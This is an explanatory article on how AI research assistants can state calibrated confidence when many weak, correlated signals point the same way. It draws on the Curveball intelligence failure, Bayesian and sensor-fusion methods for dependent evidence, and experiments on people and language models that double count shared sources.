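# How AI research assistants should state confidence when they combine many weak, correlated signals

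## What goes wrong when many weak signals are added up

A research assistant is a language model that searches, reads and writes up an answer over many steps; developers also call it a deep research agent. Its conclusions often rest on dozens of signals, pieces of evidence that each shift the odds of a claim a little but would not settle the question alone. Adding up signals works well when they are separate pieces of evidence. When several come from one origin (the first observation or document behind a report), the total looks stronger than it is, and the assistant's stated confidence (the probability or verbal certainty it attaches to its conclusion) rises too. Intelligence agencies had the same problem long before language models existed, and one of their failures is unusually well documented in public records.

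### One source, almost a hundred reports

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They assessed with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons. In earlier estimates they had judged only that it could have them. The shift came largely from a belief that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, and nearly all the information behind that belief came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. According to the WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry into the failure, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He was a fabricator, and after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no evidence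 of mobile production.

Analysts grew more confident while relying on the same original source. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested production, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents, and a year later they expressed high confidence. The drafters attributed that judgement to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides the original source, three people had supplied one report each on mobile facilities. Defense officials had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but the estimate still used his material. Another recanted in 2003.

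Senior officials assumed that the evidence was broad. One CIA division chief heard from a foreign intelligence officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed that other streams of reporting supported the case. There was very little other reporting. An aide to the CIA's deputy director later told the WMD Commission that without Curveball one other human source remained, "but not much more". The commission noticed a related flaw in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where a steady run of reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when every report came from the same source. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that, according to an analyst who spoke to the commission, Curveball's claims also pushed chemical weapons specialists towards bolder judgements, though Curveball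 claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons.

An arithmetic mistake explains only part of this failure. The CIA's specialists believed Curveball because his accounts were detailed and technically plausible, and they set aside imagery that showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. Much of the commission's criticism concerns the failure to vet him. The number of reports probably mattered most to people who saw only the conclusion and the phrase about multiple sources, and who could not see how few sources there were.

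### From question to stated confidence

Someone reading a research assistant's answer is in much the same position as those officials. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, divides their work into four stages: splitting the question into sub-questions, retrieving and filtering material, storing and pruning what was found, and writing an answer with citations. Some systems share these jobs among several agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator sets tasks, several readers extract snippets from documents in parallel, an aggregator condenses the snippets into short reports on each task, and a writer turns those reports into the final text.

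Double counting means treating reports that share an origin or an error as separate confirmations. Suppose five websites have each rewritten the same press release. Five reader agents each return a snippet from one site, the aggregator merges the snippets into a short report with five citations, and the writer sees a claim with five sources. Each agent has read its page correctly, but the system has counted one press release five times.

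The usual formal description of AI research assistants leaves room for them to count sources with a shared origin as independent evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models the assistant as a program with two main tools, a web search that returns titles and snippets and a fetch command that returns a page. The pages go into an evidence pool, and the assistant's report is a function of the question and the pool. The definition doesn't include provenance, the record of where a source's information originated and how it got there. Two of the typical failures the paper catalogues would make a shared origin harder to notice. Some agents rely on search snippets without opening the page, and some favor sources that appear early or prominently and pass over sources that contradict them.

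An assistant can also create this problem itself. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that when a system sends one document to several of its own agents, it gets several reports but no additional evidence. He tested this with synthetic documents and more than 20,000 calls to a language model. When he combined reports on a single document as if they were independent, the resulting intervals contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report and 26.3% of the time with 32.

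The model usually states its own confidence. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, asked small research agents for their confidence after each retrieval and again after the final answer. The final figure largely followed the one given after the last retrieval, before the model wrote its answer. If this holds more widely, much of the stated confidence forms while the model is reading the retrieved text, and duplicates would distort it at that stage.

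Two measures show how good such statements are. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true, so about seventy of a hundred claims stated at 70% should hold. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), and lower is better. A claim stated at 70% scores 0.09 if it is true and 0.49 if it is false. One of the agents that Xu and colleagues examined was a seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained only for correct answers. It averaged 37% correct over eight question sets, and its Brier score was 0.497, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time. Frontier models may be less overconfident, but the result shows how far stated confidence can be from accuracy when nobody has trained a model to state its confidence accurately.

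Those were short questions with known answers. For long reports, *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes an agent that attaches confidence scores to individual sections or assertions. The paper notes that these scores are hard to calibrate because open-ended reports mostly have no reference answers.

### Twelve weak signals

The arithmetic of combining evidence is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for the claim against nine chances against it. A signal changes the odds through its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a signal that is right 60% of the time. It points to the claim in 60% of the cases where the claim is true and in 40% of the cases where it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

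$$\frac{1}{9}\times 1.5=\frac{1}{6}$$

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of one in seven, so a single weak signal has raised the probability of the claim from 10% to about 14%.

Many people prefer to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because they can then combine evidence by adding instead of multiplying. The prior in this example has log-odds of −2.20 (using natural logarithms), and the signal adds 0.41.

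A second signal of the same quality adds another 0.41 to the log-odds only if the two signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one signal doesn't help predict the other. If the claim is true, two such signals both point to it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and if it is false, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the second signal is a copy of the first, both point to a true claim with probability 0.6 and to a false one with probability 0.4, so the pair has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the first signal alone.

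Bara describes two groups of three analysts who all forecast that a company will default. In the first group, one analyst went through the audited books, another looked at bank payment records, and the third talked to suppliers. The analysts in the second group argue for the forecast in three different ways, but all their arguments go back to one credit-rating report. Each group produces three reports, and their votes may be the same. The important difference is dependence, a tendency of signals to be right or wrong together beyond what the truth of the claim explains. Agreement alone is no sign of trouble, since good signals agree with each other by agreeing with the facts.

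Now let twelve signals, each right 60% of the time, all point to the claim with the 10% prior. If they are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 multiplied by itself twelve times, which comes to about 130:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 1.5^{12}\approx\frac{130}{9}\approx 14.4$$

Odds of 14.4 to 1 are a probability of 94%, which is right if the twelve signals are independent. If all twelve are copies of one signal, the right probability is 14%, the same as for a single signal. The assistant may see the same twelve passages in both cases. If the signals partly overlap, the right probability is somewhere in between.

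Independent signals as weak as those in the example seldom all agree. Even when the claim is true, all twelve would point to it only about once in 460 cases, while copies of one signal would always agree. In a real search, a long unbroken run of weak evidence in one direction is therefore some reason to suspect that the signals have a common origin, or that the search kept only the favourable results.

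### The cost of discounting too much

One remedy is to count each origin once and ignore the repeats, which is correct if they really are repeats. But if the twelve signals are independent, an assistant that counts them as one will state 14% confidence when the evidence supports 94%.

The Brier score adds the same penalty for overcounting as for undercounting in this example. When the signals are copies, stating 94% gives an average penalty of 0.75, against 0.12 for the correct 14%. When they are independent, stating 14% gives 0.69, against 0.06 for the correct 94%. The excess is 0.63 in both cases because it equals the square of the difference between the stated probability and the correct one. A forecaster therefore does best, on average, by stating its true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with that property proper. One mistake may still be much worse than the other for a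 particular decision, since a false alarm and a missed warning rarely do equal harm.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) found in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that language models made the second mistake when instructed to. The study used small artificial worlds in which two sources gave three reports each, every report was right 65% of the time, and a program could compute the exact probability from the information in the prompt. In one condition, the three reports from a source shared a label but erred independently, so each deserved full weight. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol complied almost perfectly, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044 for both, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

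With even prior odds and all six reports in agreement, the probability is nearly 98% if the reports are independent and about 78% if only one report per source counts, which accounts for the size of that miss. For a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction did harm when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. A shared label therefore doesn't determine how much evidence a report adds, and a blanket rule against double counting can do as much harm as good.

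### How people do on the same task

How people combine correlated signals is a natural baseline for AI research assistants, because language models learned from human writing and people read their reports. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) asked students to estimate how many items an imaginary container held and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each generated an unbiased but noisy estimate. Participants saw A's estimate directly and received the others through three intermediaries. In the control group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates from B, C and D unchanged. In the other group, each intermediary first averaged its computer's estimate with A's.

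In one round the four computers drew 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw those numbers. The other group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, but could work out the original draws because they knew A's figure and the averaging rule. The correct answer for both groups was the average of the four draws, 7.75. Someone who simply averaged the processed numbers would count A's high figure several times and answer 9.88. The median answer was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the group with overlapping reports.

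The pattern held across rounds, with estimates too high or too low depending on where A's figure lay. When A drew a low 2,543 and the correct answer was about 7,232, the control group's median matched the correct answer, while the median of the group with overlapping reports was 6,395. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in nine of ten rounds. Participants with overlapping reports earned about two euros less than the control group, or about seven less when the stakes were tripled. The higher stakes made people spend longer on the task but did not make them more accurate.

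Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* six years later, with more treatments. Its online appendix uses an index on which 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete double counting. The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without, with 47 people in each group. When the stakes were tripled, the medians were 0.65 and 0.02. When the economists fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to correct, and the remaining 83% centred on 0.79.

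The two versions of the paper differ on the cause. In the working paper, Enke and Zimmermann thought people could not do the inference, because higher stakes didn't help and performance was linked to school grades and test scores. In the published article, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), they argue that most participants had the necessary skills but approached the problem wrongly, and they report that drawing participants' attention to the underlying independent signals had large effects. The median index fell to 0.00 in the simplified version of the task, which supports the later explanation and suggests that people can correct for a shared origin if the structure is small enough to see.

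Enke and Zimmermann found the same neglect of correlation when they gave other participants two newspaper articles about correlated forecasts of German economic growth. They also let 288 people trade assets whose value depended on the container estimates, to see whether a market would remove the error. Prices overshot by about as much as individual beliefs did, and ten rounds of feedback did not correct them.

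Participants in these experiments gave a best estimate but were not asked how confident they were in it. The economists' formal model does imply overconfidence, though. In the simple case of two reports with the kind of overlap used here, the estimate's true variance is a quarter larger than the variance that a person who fully neglects the overlap would compute.

### Four views of what to state

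There are four views on how an assistant should state its confidence when twelve signals agree but it isn't sure where they came from. The first is that it should explicitly model how the signals depend on each other and state the single probability the model yields. The second, more cautious view is that the dependence is usually unknown, so the assistant should claim only what would be true under any dependence. The third, long favoured by intelligence analysts and others who advise decision-makers, is that it should give a probability and separately judge how good and how complete the evidence is. The fourth is that such reasoning deserves little trust by itself, and that a stated confidence should be trusted only after it has been trained and scored against known outcomes.

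## The case for one probability from an explicit model of dependence

People often consult a research assistant to help them make a decision, and for that they need a probability. Suppose missing a true claim would do a decision-maker three times as much harm as acting on a false one. They should then act whenever the probability is above 25%. The twelve weak signals gave 94% if they were independent and 14% if they were copies, and that range doesn't help this person decide whether to act. On the Bayesian view, dependence is one more unknown quantity for the assistant to estimate.

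Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, argued that decisions should rest on all available information, and built a model that merges several sources into one distribution and allows for dependence between them. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, calls such procedures supra-Bayesian. The decision-maker treats the experts' opinions as data and uses them to update a prior with Bayes' rule.

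### The effective number of signals

How many independent signals would carry the same information as a given set of dependent ones? Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, answered this for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution. Let each of $k$ signals be an estimate with error variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average of the $k$ estimates has the error variance

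$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho]$$

The first term in the numerator collects the individual variances, and the second collects the covariances between pairs. The average of $n$ independent estimates has the variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of signals:

$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, all $k$ signals count in full, and if it is 1, they count as one. At $\rho=0.3$, twelve signals are worth 12/4.3, or about 2.8. In the normal model, a set of signals that all have the same value shifts the log-odds by $n$ times as much as one of them would. Each signal in the example adds 0.405 to a prior of −2.20, so the total is

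$$-2.20+2.79\times 0.405\approx -1.07$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 26%, just enough for the decision-maker with the 25% threshold to act.

More signals of the same kind would barely change the answer. As $k$ grows, the effective number of signals approaches $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here. Going from 12 signals to 24 raises that number from 2.8 to 3.0, and infinitely many would bring the probability only to 30%. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

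Human experts are often more strongly correlated than this. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reports an average correlation of 0.60 between thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell. It also cites correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. With $\rho=0.6$, thirteen forecasters are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. However, some of these figures may overstate $\rho$, because good forecasters also agree by being right, so their forecasts can be more correlated than their errors. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between the pieces of information experts use is a central influence on how much they agree. This suggests that a research assistant should look for dependence in the data behind the documents.

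### Yes-or-no signals

The formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed, equally variable and equally correlated. A signal that only points for or against a claim does not meet these conditions, so the 26% is an approximation.

The formula slightly overstates how much agreeing reports are worth in the artificial worlds of Shao and colleagues. Each source in those worlds was right with a fixed probability, and its three reports repeated what it said with occasional random errors. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports at $\rho=0.3$ and 1.27 at $\rho=0.6$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36.

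The difference grows with the number of reports. If all twelve signals in the example descend from one source in this way, and $\rho$ is still 0.3, the exact answer is 19%. Twelve agreeing reports leave almost no doubt about what the source contained, so only the source's own reliability of 67% still matters.

Signals can also be correlated without sharing a source. Some questions are straightforward and others are misleading, so the reliability of all the signals may vary together from one question to the next. If that reliability averages 60% and follows a beta distribution (a standard way to describe a varying proportion), the same $\rho$ of 0.3 gives an exact answer of 30%. The correlation between pairs of yes-or-no signals therefore doesn't determine the answer, although 26% is a fair middle value for this example.

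### How much one document can supply

Giving every document exactly one vote would be too strict, because a reader can misread a document and a second reader may get it right. Bara's model separates the two sources of error. The document differs from the truth by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reading adds a further error with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, averaging $m$ readings gradually removes them, but it cannot remove the document's error. The precision of the average, which is the inverse of its error variance, is

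$$J_m=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\nu^2/m}$$

As the number of readings $m$ grows, the precision approaches an information ceiling of $1/\sigma^2$, the precision of a perfect reading of the document. Each new reading adds some precision, but the amount shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$.

A similar limit holds without the assumption of normal errors. Bara shows that reports generated solely from a document cannot together contain more information about the truth than the document does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. The limit does not apply when a language model corrects the document or fills its gaps from what it learned in training, because the model is then using a second source of evidence.

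Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes on the same page. If their reading errors have a correlation of $\gamma$, part of the reading error survives averaging too, and the ceiling falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2}$$

Bara estimated these quantities for a small language model that read memos about the revenue of invented companies: $\sigma^2$ was about 2,519, $\nu^2$ about 5,108 and $\gamma$ about 0.72. If the reading errors were independent, unlimited readings of one memo would be as informative as 3.0 single readings of separate memos. With the estimated correlation, they are only as informative as 1.2 such readings.

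The effective-number formula gives both ceilings as $1/\rho$. Here $\rho$ is the share of a reading's error variance that all the readings have in common. It is 0.33 if they share only the document's error and 0.81 if they also share reading errors.

### Building the calculation into an assistant

When a language model reads thirty pages in one prompt and then states a probability, there is nowhere to insert $\rho$. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes that a language model interpret each source and a fixed formula combine the interpretations.

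The model reads one source at a time and returns the hypothesis it draws from the source, a reliability class, a short rationale and the provenance. Wu bases the reliability class on observable facts, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a rationale grounded in it, because the model's own confidence is poorly calibrated. The system then uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate two rates for each class: how often a reading supports a hypothesis that is true ($\alpha$), and how often it supports one that is false ($\beta$). A supporting reading has the likelihood ratio $\alpha/\beta$.

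Next, the system groups the records by origin, discounts within each group and adds across groups:

$$\text{log-odds}=\text{prior log-odds}+\sum_{\text{groups}}\frac{1}{1+\rho(m-1)}\sum_{\text{records}}\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Here $m$ is the number of records in a group, and the discount is the effective number of signals divided by the actual number.

Grouping matters most when the duplicates are unevenly spread. Suppose nine of the twelve signals are rewrites of one press release, with a correlation of 0.9 among them, and the other three are independent. The nine count as 1.1 independent signals, so the total is 4.1 and the probability is 37%. If the system instead applied the average correlation of all pairs, 0.49, to the whole set, it would discount the three independent signals too, giving a total of 1.9 and a probability of 19%.

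Wu's formula also takes into account sources that fail to support the hypothesis. Suppose each source supports a true hypothesis 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the prior is 20%. If two of three sources support the hypothesis, its probability is 39%. If two of six do, it is about 0.1%, because four sources that would probably have supported a true hypothesis did not. A system that counts only supporting sources would treat the two cases alike. An assistant that searches the web has to apply the formula carefully, because a page its search never returned is not evidence against the hypothesis.

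Someone who disagrees with the grouping or with $\rho$ can change it and recalculate without having the model read the sources again. Wu derived the formula but has not deployed it. The system behind the paper's results still adds up hand-set weights, and none of the paper's experiments compares ways of combining the records. Wu has not tested the grouping or fitted $\rho$, but proposes choosing the value that makes the combined probabilities best fit a set of known outcomes.

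### When the average is too timid

So far the model of dependence has mostly lowered the assistant's confidence, but it can also raise it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads, so the probability that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters saw that same flip, they both say 2/3, and the combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin and both landed heads, each forecaster still says 2/3, but the combined probability is 4/5.

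Averaging gives 2/3 either way. It is too timid when forecasters have different information, because each of them stays close to 50% for lack of what the others know. The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the average further from 50%:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=d\times\text{(average log-odds of the forecasts)}$$

In the coin example, the right $d$ is 1 if the forecasters saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones, so $d$ equals the effective number of signals. Extremizing and discounting for shared origins therefore both use an estimate of this number. If the prior is not 50%, the average should move away from the prior rather than from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows that this improves the guaranteed accuracy when forecasters' information has diminishing returns, even if an adversary chooses how the information is spread among them.

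Satopää and colleagues tested a version of the idea on forecasts of 123 world events by 44 "superforecasters", the best performers in a tournament run for US intelligence. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.132. A model that used the forecasts to estimate how much the forecasters' information overlapped lowered the score to 0.123. The researchers also note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. The members are well informed and work together, so each forecast already reflects most of what the others know.

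Tests on language models have given mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a language model ten times on each question and averages the answers. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by a fixed $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 70% into 81%, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Ten runs of one model share most of their knowledge, so the theory suggests only a small adjustment away from 50%. The gain may have come mainly from correcting the model's tendency to answer too close to 50%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same type of correction to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse.

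The same model can need different corrections on different kinds of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that one model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Pushing every average further from 50% by the same factor would make the overconfidence on Polymarket questions worse.

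### When ρ is a guess

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has measured $\rho$ for the twelve passages an assistant happened to find. The objection is serious because the combined result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, as Winkler noted in 1981. The table shows how sensitive the result is in the example, and its last two columns give the exact answers for the two kinds of yes-or-no signals described above.

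| ρ | Effective number of signals | Probability from the formula | Exact, if all signals repeat one source | Exact, if reliability varies by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 72% | 36% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 53% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 34% | 21% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 26% | 19% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The answer changes most at the top of the table, where the dependence is so slight that an assistant could easily overlook it. A correlation of 0.05 lowers the formula's answer by more than twenty points, and it lowers the exact answer by almost sixty if the signals all repeat one source. Once $\rho$ is above 0.3, a poor guess at its value has little effect on the answer.

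A Bayesian would reply that leaving $\rho$ out is also a guess. An assistant that adds up its signals assumes that $\rho$ is 0, and one that counts each origin once assumes that $\rho$ is 1 within an origin. An explicit estimate at least lets others see the assumption and dispute it. Some evidence also suggests that people can estimate correlations usefully. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that experience with the variables and training in an assessment method both helped somewhat. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging estimates from several experts or several methods can improve accuracy.

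The assistant doesn't have to settle on one value of $\rho$, either. It can give several possible values a prior weight and update those weights using the signals. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that the twelve signals are independent and a 1% chance that they are all copies of one. The correct probability for the claim is then 18%, although the 99% weight on independence might suggest an answer close to 94%. Twelve independent signals of this quality would all point to the claim only about once in 4,300 cases, while copies would do so in 42% of cases. Once all twelve agree, copying is therefore by far the more likely explanation, despite its prior weight of 1%.

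That calculation assumes that the signals are right only 60% of the time and that the assistant kept the unfavourable ones. If the signals are stronger, their agreement is less surprising. The calculation also needs a prior probability of copying, since Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. It still shows that 94% is the right answer only for an assistant that is almost certain the signals are independent.

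How much a poor guess matters also depends on the decision. Someone who will act only if the claim is more likely than not should act only if $\rho$ is below about 0.11 by the formula, or below about 0.02 if the signals all repeat one source. The advice is therefore not to act unless the assistant has good reason to think the signals are nearly independent. For the decision-maker with the 25% threshold, the advice changes at a $\rho$ of about 0.31 by the formula, almost exactly at the guess of 0.3, and at about 0.13 and 0.4 in the two exact models. In that case the assistant should trace where the twelve passages came from before it gives a number.

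## The case for claiming only what holds under unknown dependence

An assistant often cannot trace where its passages came from, because a page may cite no source or cite a document that no longer exists. On the cautious view, the assistant should then claim only as much confidence as it could justify if its signals shared an origin.

Bara calculates how far off a single answer can be when the assistant doesn't know whether its signals are copies. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, support a claim with even prior odds. Any single answer is then at least 7.2 points off in one of two cases, either when one report copies the other or when they are independent. For the twelve weak signals, even the midpoint between 14% and 94% is about 40 points off in both cases.

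### Fusion rules for unknown correlation

Engineers who merge estimates from several sensors have the same problem. In a network of vehicles, each vehicle passes on estimates that already contain what others have sent it, and soon nobody can say which measurement came from where. Julier and Uhlmann proposed a rule for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. For two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one quantity, with error variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, the combined estimate $x$ and its variance $P$ are

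$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{\omega\,x_1}{P_1}+\frac{(1-\omega)\,x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

Here $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to minimize $P$. If the errors were independent, both estimates would get a weight of 1. Covariance intersection makes the weights sum to 1 instead, and the same formula works for any number of estimates. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, prove that $P$ is never smaller than the real error variance, whatever the correlation, provided that the variances given for the original estimates don't understate their real error variances.

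For a single quantity the proof is short. The combined error is a weighted average of the two errors, and it varies most when they are perfectly correlated. Its variance is then

$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{P_1}}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{P_2}}\right)^2\le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2}\right)=P$$

because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

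If the same report arrives twice, covariance intersection returns the original report, because the two estimates and their variances are equal and the weights sum to one. Combining two different reports of equal quality doesn't reduce the variance either. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. The combined variance would be 1/2 if their errors were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If one estimate of a single quantity is more precise than the other, the best $\omega$ puts all the weight on the more precise one. Combining estimates with this rule reduces uncertainty only when they describe several quantities and are precise about different ones.

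Forsling and colleagues also simulated a car and a truck that track a van approaching a junction and exchange estimates. When the car combined the estimates as if they were independent, its calculated uncertainty became so small that it gave new measurements too little weight, and its estimate overshot the van's turn. This did not happen with covariance intersection. An assistant that double counts early reports could likewise give too little weight to contrary evidence it finds later.

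*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) presents a similar rule for belief functions, which let a report partly support a claim and leave the rest of the belief uncommitted. Suppose each of twelve reports gives a claim 20% support and leaves 80% uncommitted. The standard rule for independent reports multiplies the uncommitted shares, which leaves $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, uncommitted and raises support to 93%. Denœux's cautious rule uses the smallest uncommitted share instead. All twelve shares are 80%, so support stays at 20%. Under this rule, counting the same report twice doesn't change the result.

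Denœux tested both rules on simulated objects that belonged to one of two classes and had ten measured features. The standard rule classified them better when the features were independent, and the cautious rule did better when nine of the ten were correlated. The test measured how well the rules separated the classes, not whether the resulting degrees of belief were calibrated. The cautious rule also assumes that every source is reliable. It keeps the strongest support for each claim, so one source that confidently fabricates evidence could determine the result.

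### One cautious number for the twelve signals

A similar rule for probabilities gives each signal a weight $w_i$ and makes the weights sum to one:

$$\text{log-odds}=\text{prior log-odds}+\sum_i w_i\log(\text{likelihood ratio}_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The twelve signals all have the same likelihood ratio, so any weights that sum to one give 14%, the same answer as a single signal. The weights should depend on how good each signal is, not on whether it supports the claim. Otherwise, the assistant could give all the weight to the most favourable signal. Covariance intersection meets this condition because its weight $\omega$ depends only on the variances.

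The main objection is that evidence can no longer accumulate. A thirteenth copy leaves the answer at 14%, as it should, but a thousand independent signals would also leave it there. *State Estimation* (2026) makes the same criticism of covariance intersection, which treats all data as totally correlated and cannot use whatever independent information they contain. Averaging log-odds also forgoes extremizing, which has often improved averaged forecasts in the studies that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites. Shao and colleagues measured the same kind of loss when models counted each source once.

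A reader who sees only 14% also can't tell whether it came from one well-understood signal or from twelve that might justify 94%. An assistant could show the difference by separately rating how good and complete its evidence is (basis confidence), or by stating a range.

### Stating a range

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the standard work on probabilities stated as ranges. Walley interprets the ends of a range as betting prices. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for a ticket that is worth 1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell. To find such a range, one can list every probability model that seems tenable, update each by Bayes' rule and report the lowest and highest results.

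For the twelve signals, the range runs from 14% if all are copies to 94% if all are independent. The range comes from not knowing how the signals are related, even though the quality of each one is known. In *Ambiguous Correlation*, Epstein and Halevy (2019) found in experiments that people's choices can reflect this kind of doubt, and they distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty about unknown odds.

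The two figures are not strict bounds, however, because the fact that each signal is right 60% of the time does not determine how often all twelve agree. The chance that all twelve support the claim could be anywhere from 0% to 60% if it is true, and from 0% to 40% if it is false. Suppose the evidence for true claims is usually mixed, so that all twelve signals support a true claim only 10% of the time, while false claims spread by copying and get unanimous support 40% of the time. Unanimous support then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and lowers the probability of the claim from 10% to about 3%. If instead the signals are never all wrong together, unanimous support proves the claim. An assistant that knows only the reliabilities would strictly have to report a range of 0% to 100%.

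Covariance intersection's guarantee does not help here, because it concerns the variance of errors. *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) proves a weaker guarantee for whole distributions, but assumes that they cover an unlimited range of values, so it does not apply to yes-or-no claims. The range of 14% to 94% therefore assumes that the dependence lies between none and complete copying, as in the models of the previous section. It also assumes that the signals are right 60% of the time. If they are right only 55% of the time, the range is 12% to 55%.

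Another approach is to limit how strong the dependence can be. Levy and Razin's *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures* measures this limit by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often signals occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Suppose unanimous support is between half and twice as likely as under independence, whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio of 130 could then rise or fall by a factor of up to four, giving a probability of 78% to 98% that the claim is true. But this limit assumes there is no copying, which would make unanimous support for a true claim about 275 times as likely as under independence.

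### When a range is enough to decide

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose missing a true claim would do seven times as much harm as acting on a false one, perhaps because acting only means ordering an inspection. The decision-maker should then act if the probability is above 12.5%. The prior of 10% is below this threshold, but the whole range from 14% to 94% is above it, so they should order the inspection whether or not the signals are copies. Now suppose acting means publishing a serious accusation, and a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as missing a true one. The threshold is then 95%, and the whole range is below it, so the decision-maker should not publish.

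For the decision-maker with the 25% threshold, the range includes probabilities on both sides, and people who work with ranges disagree about what to do then. One common rule is to choose the action whose worst expected harm is smallest. If acting on a false claim does 1 unit of harm and missing a true one does 3, the worst expected harm is 0.86 for acting (at a probability of 14%) and about 2.8 for not acting (at 94%), so by this rule the decision-maker should act.

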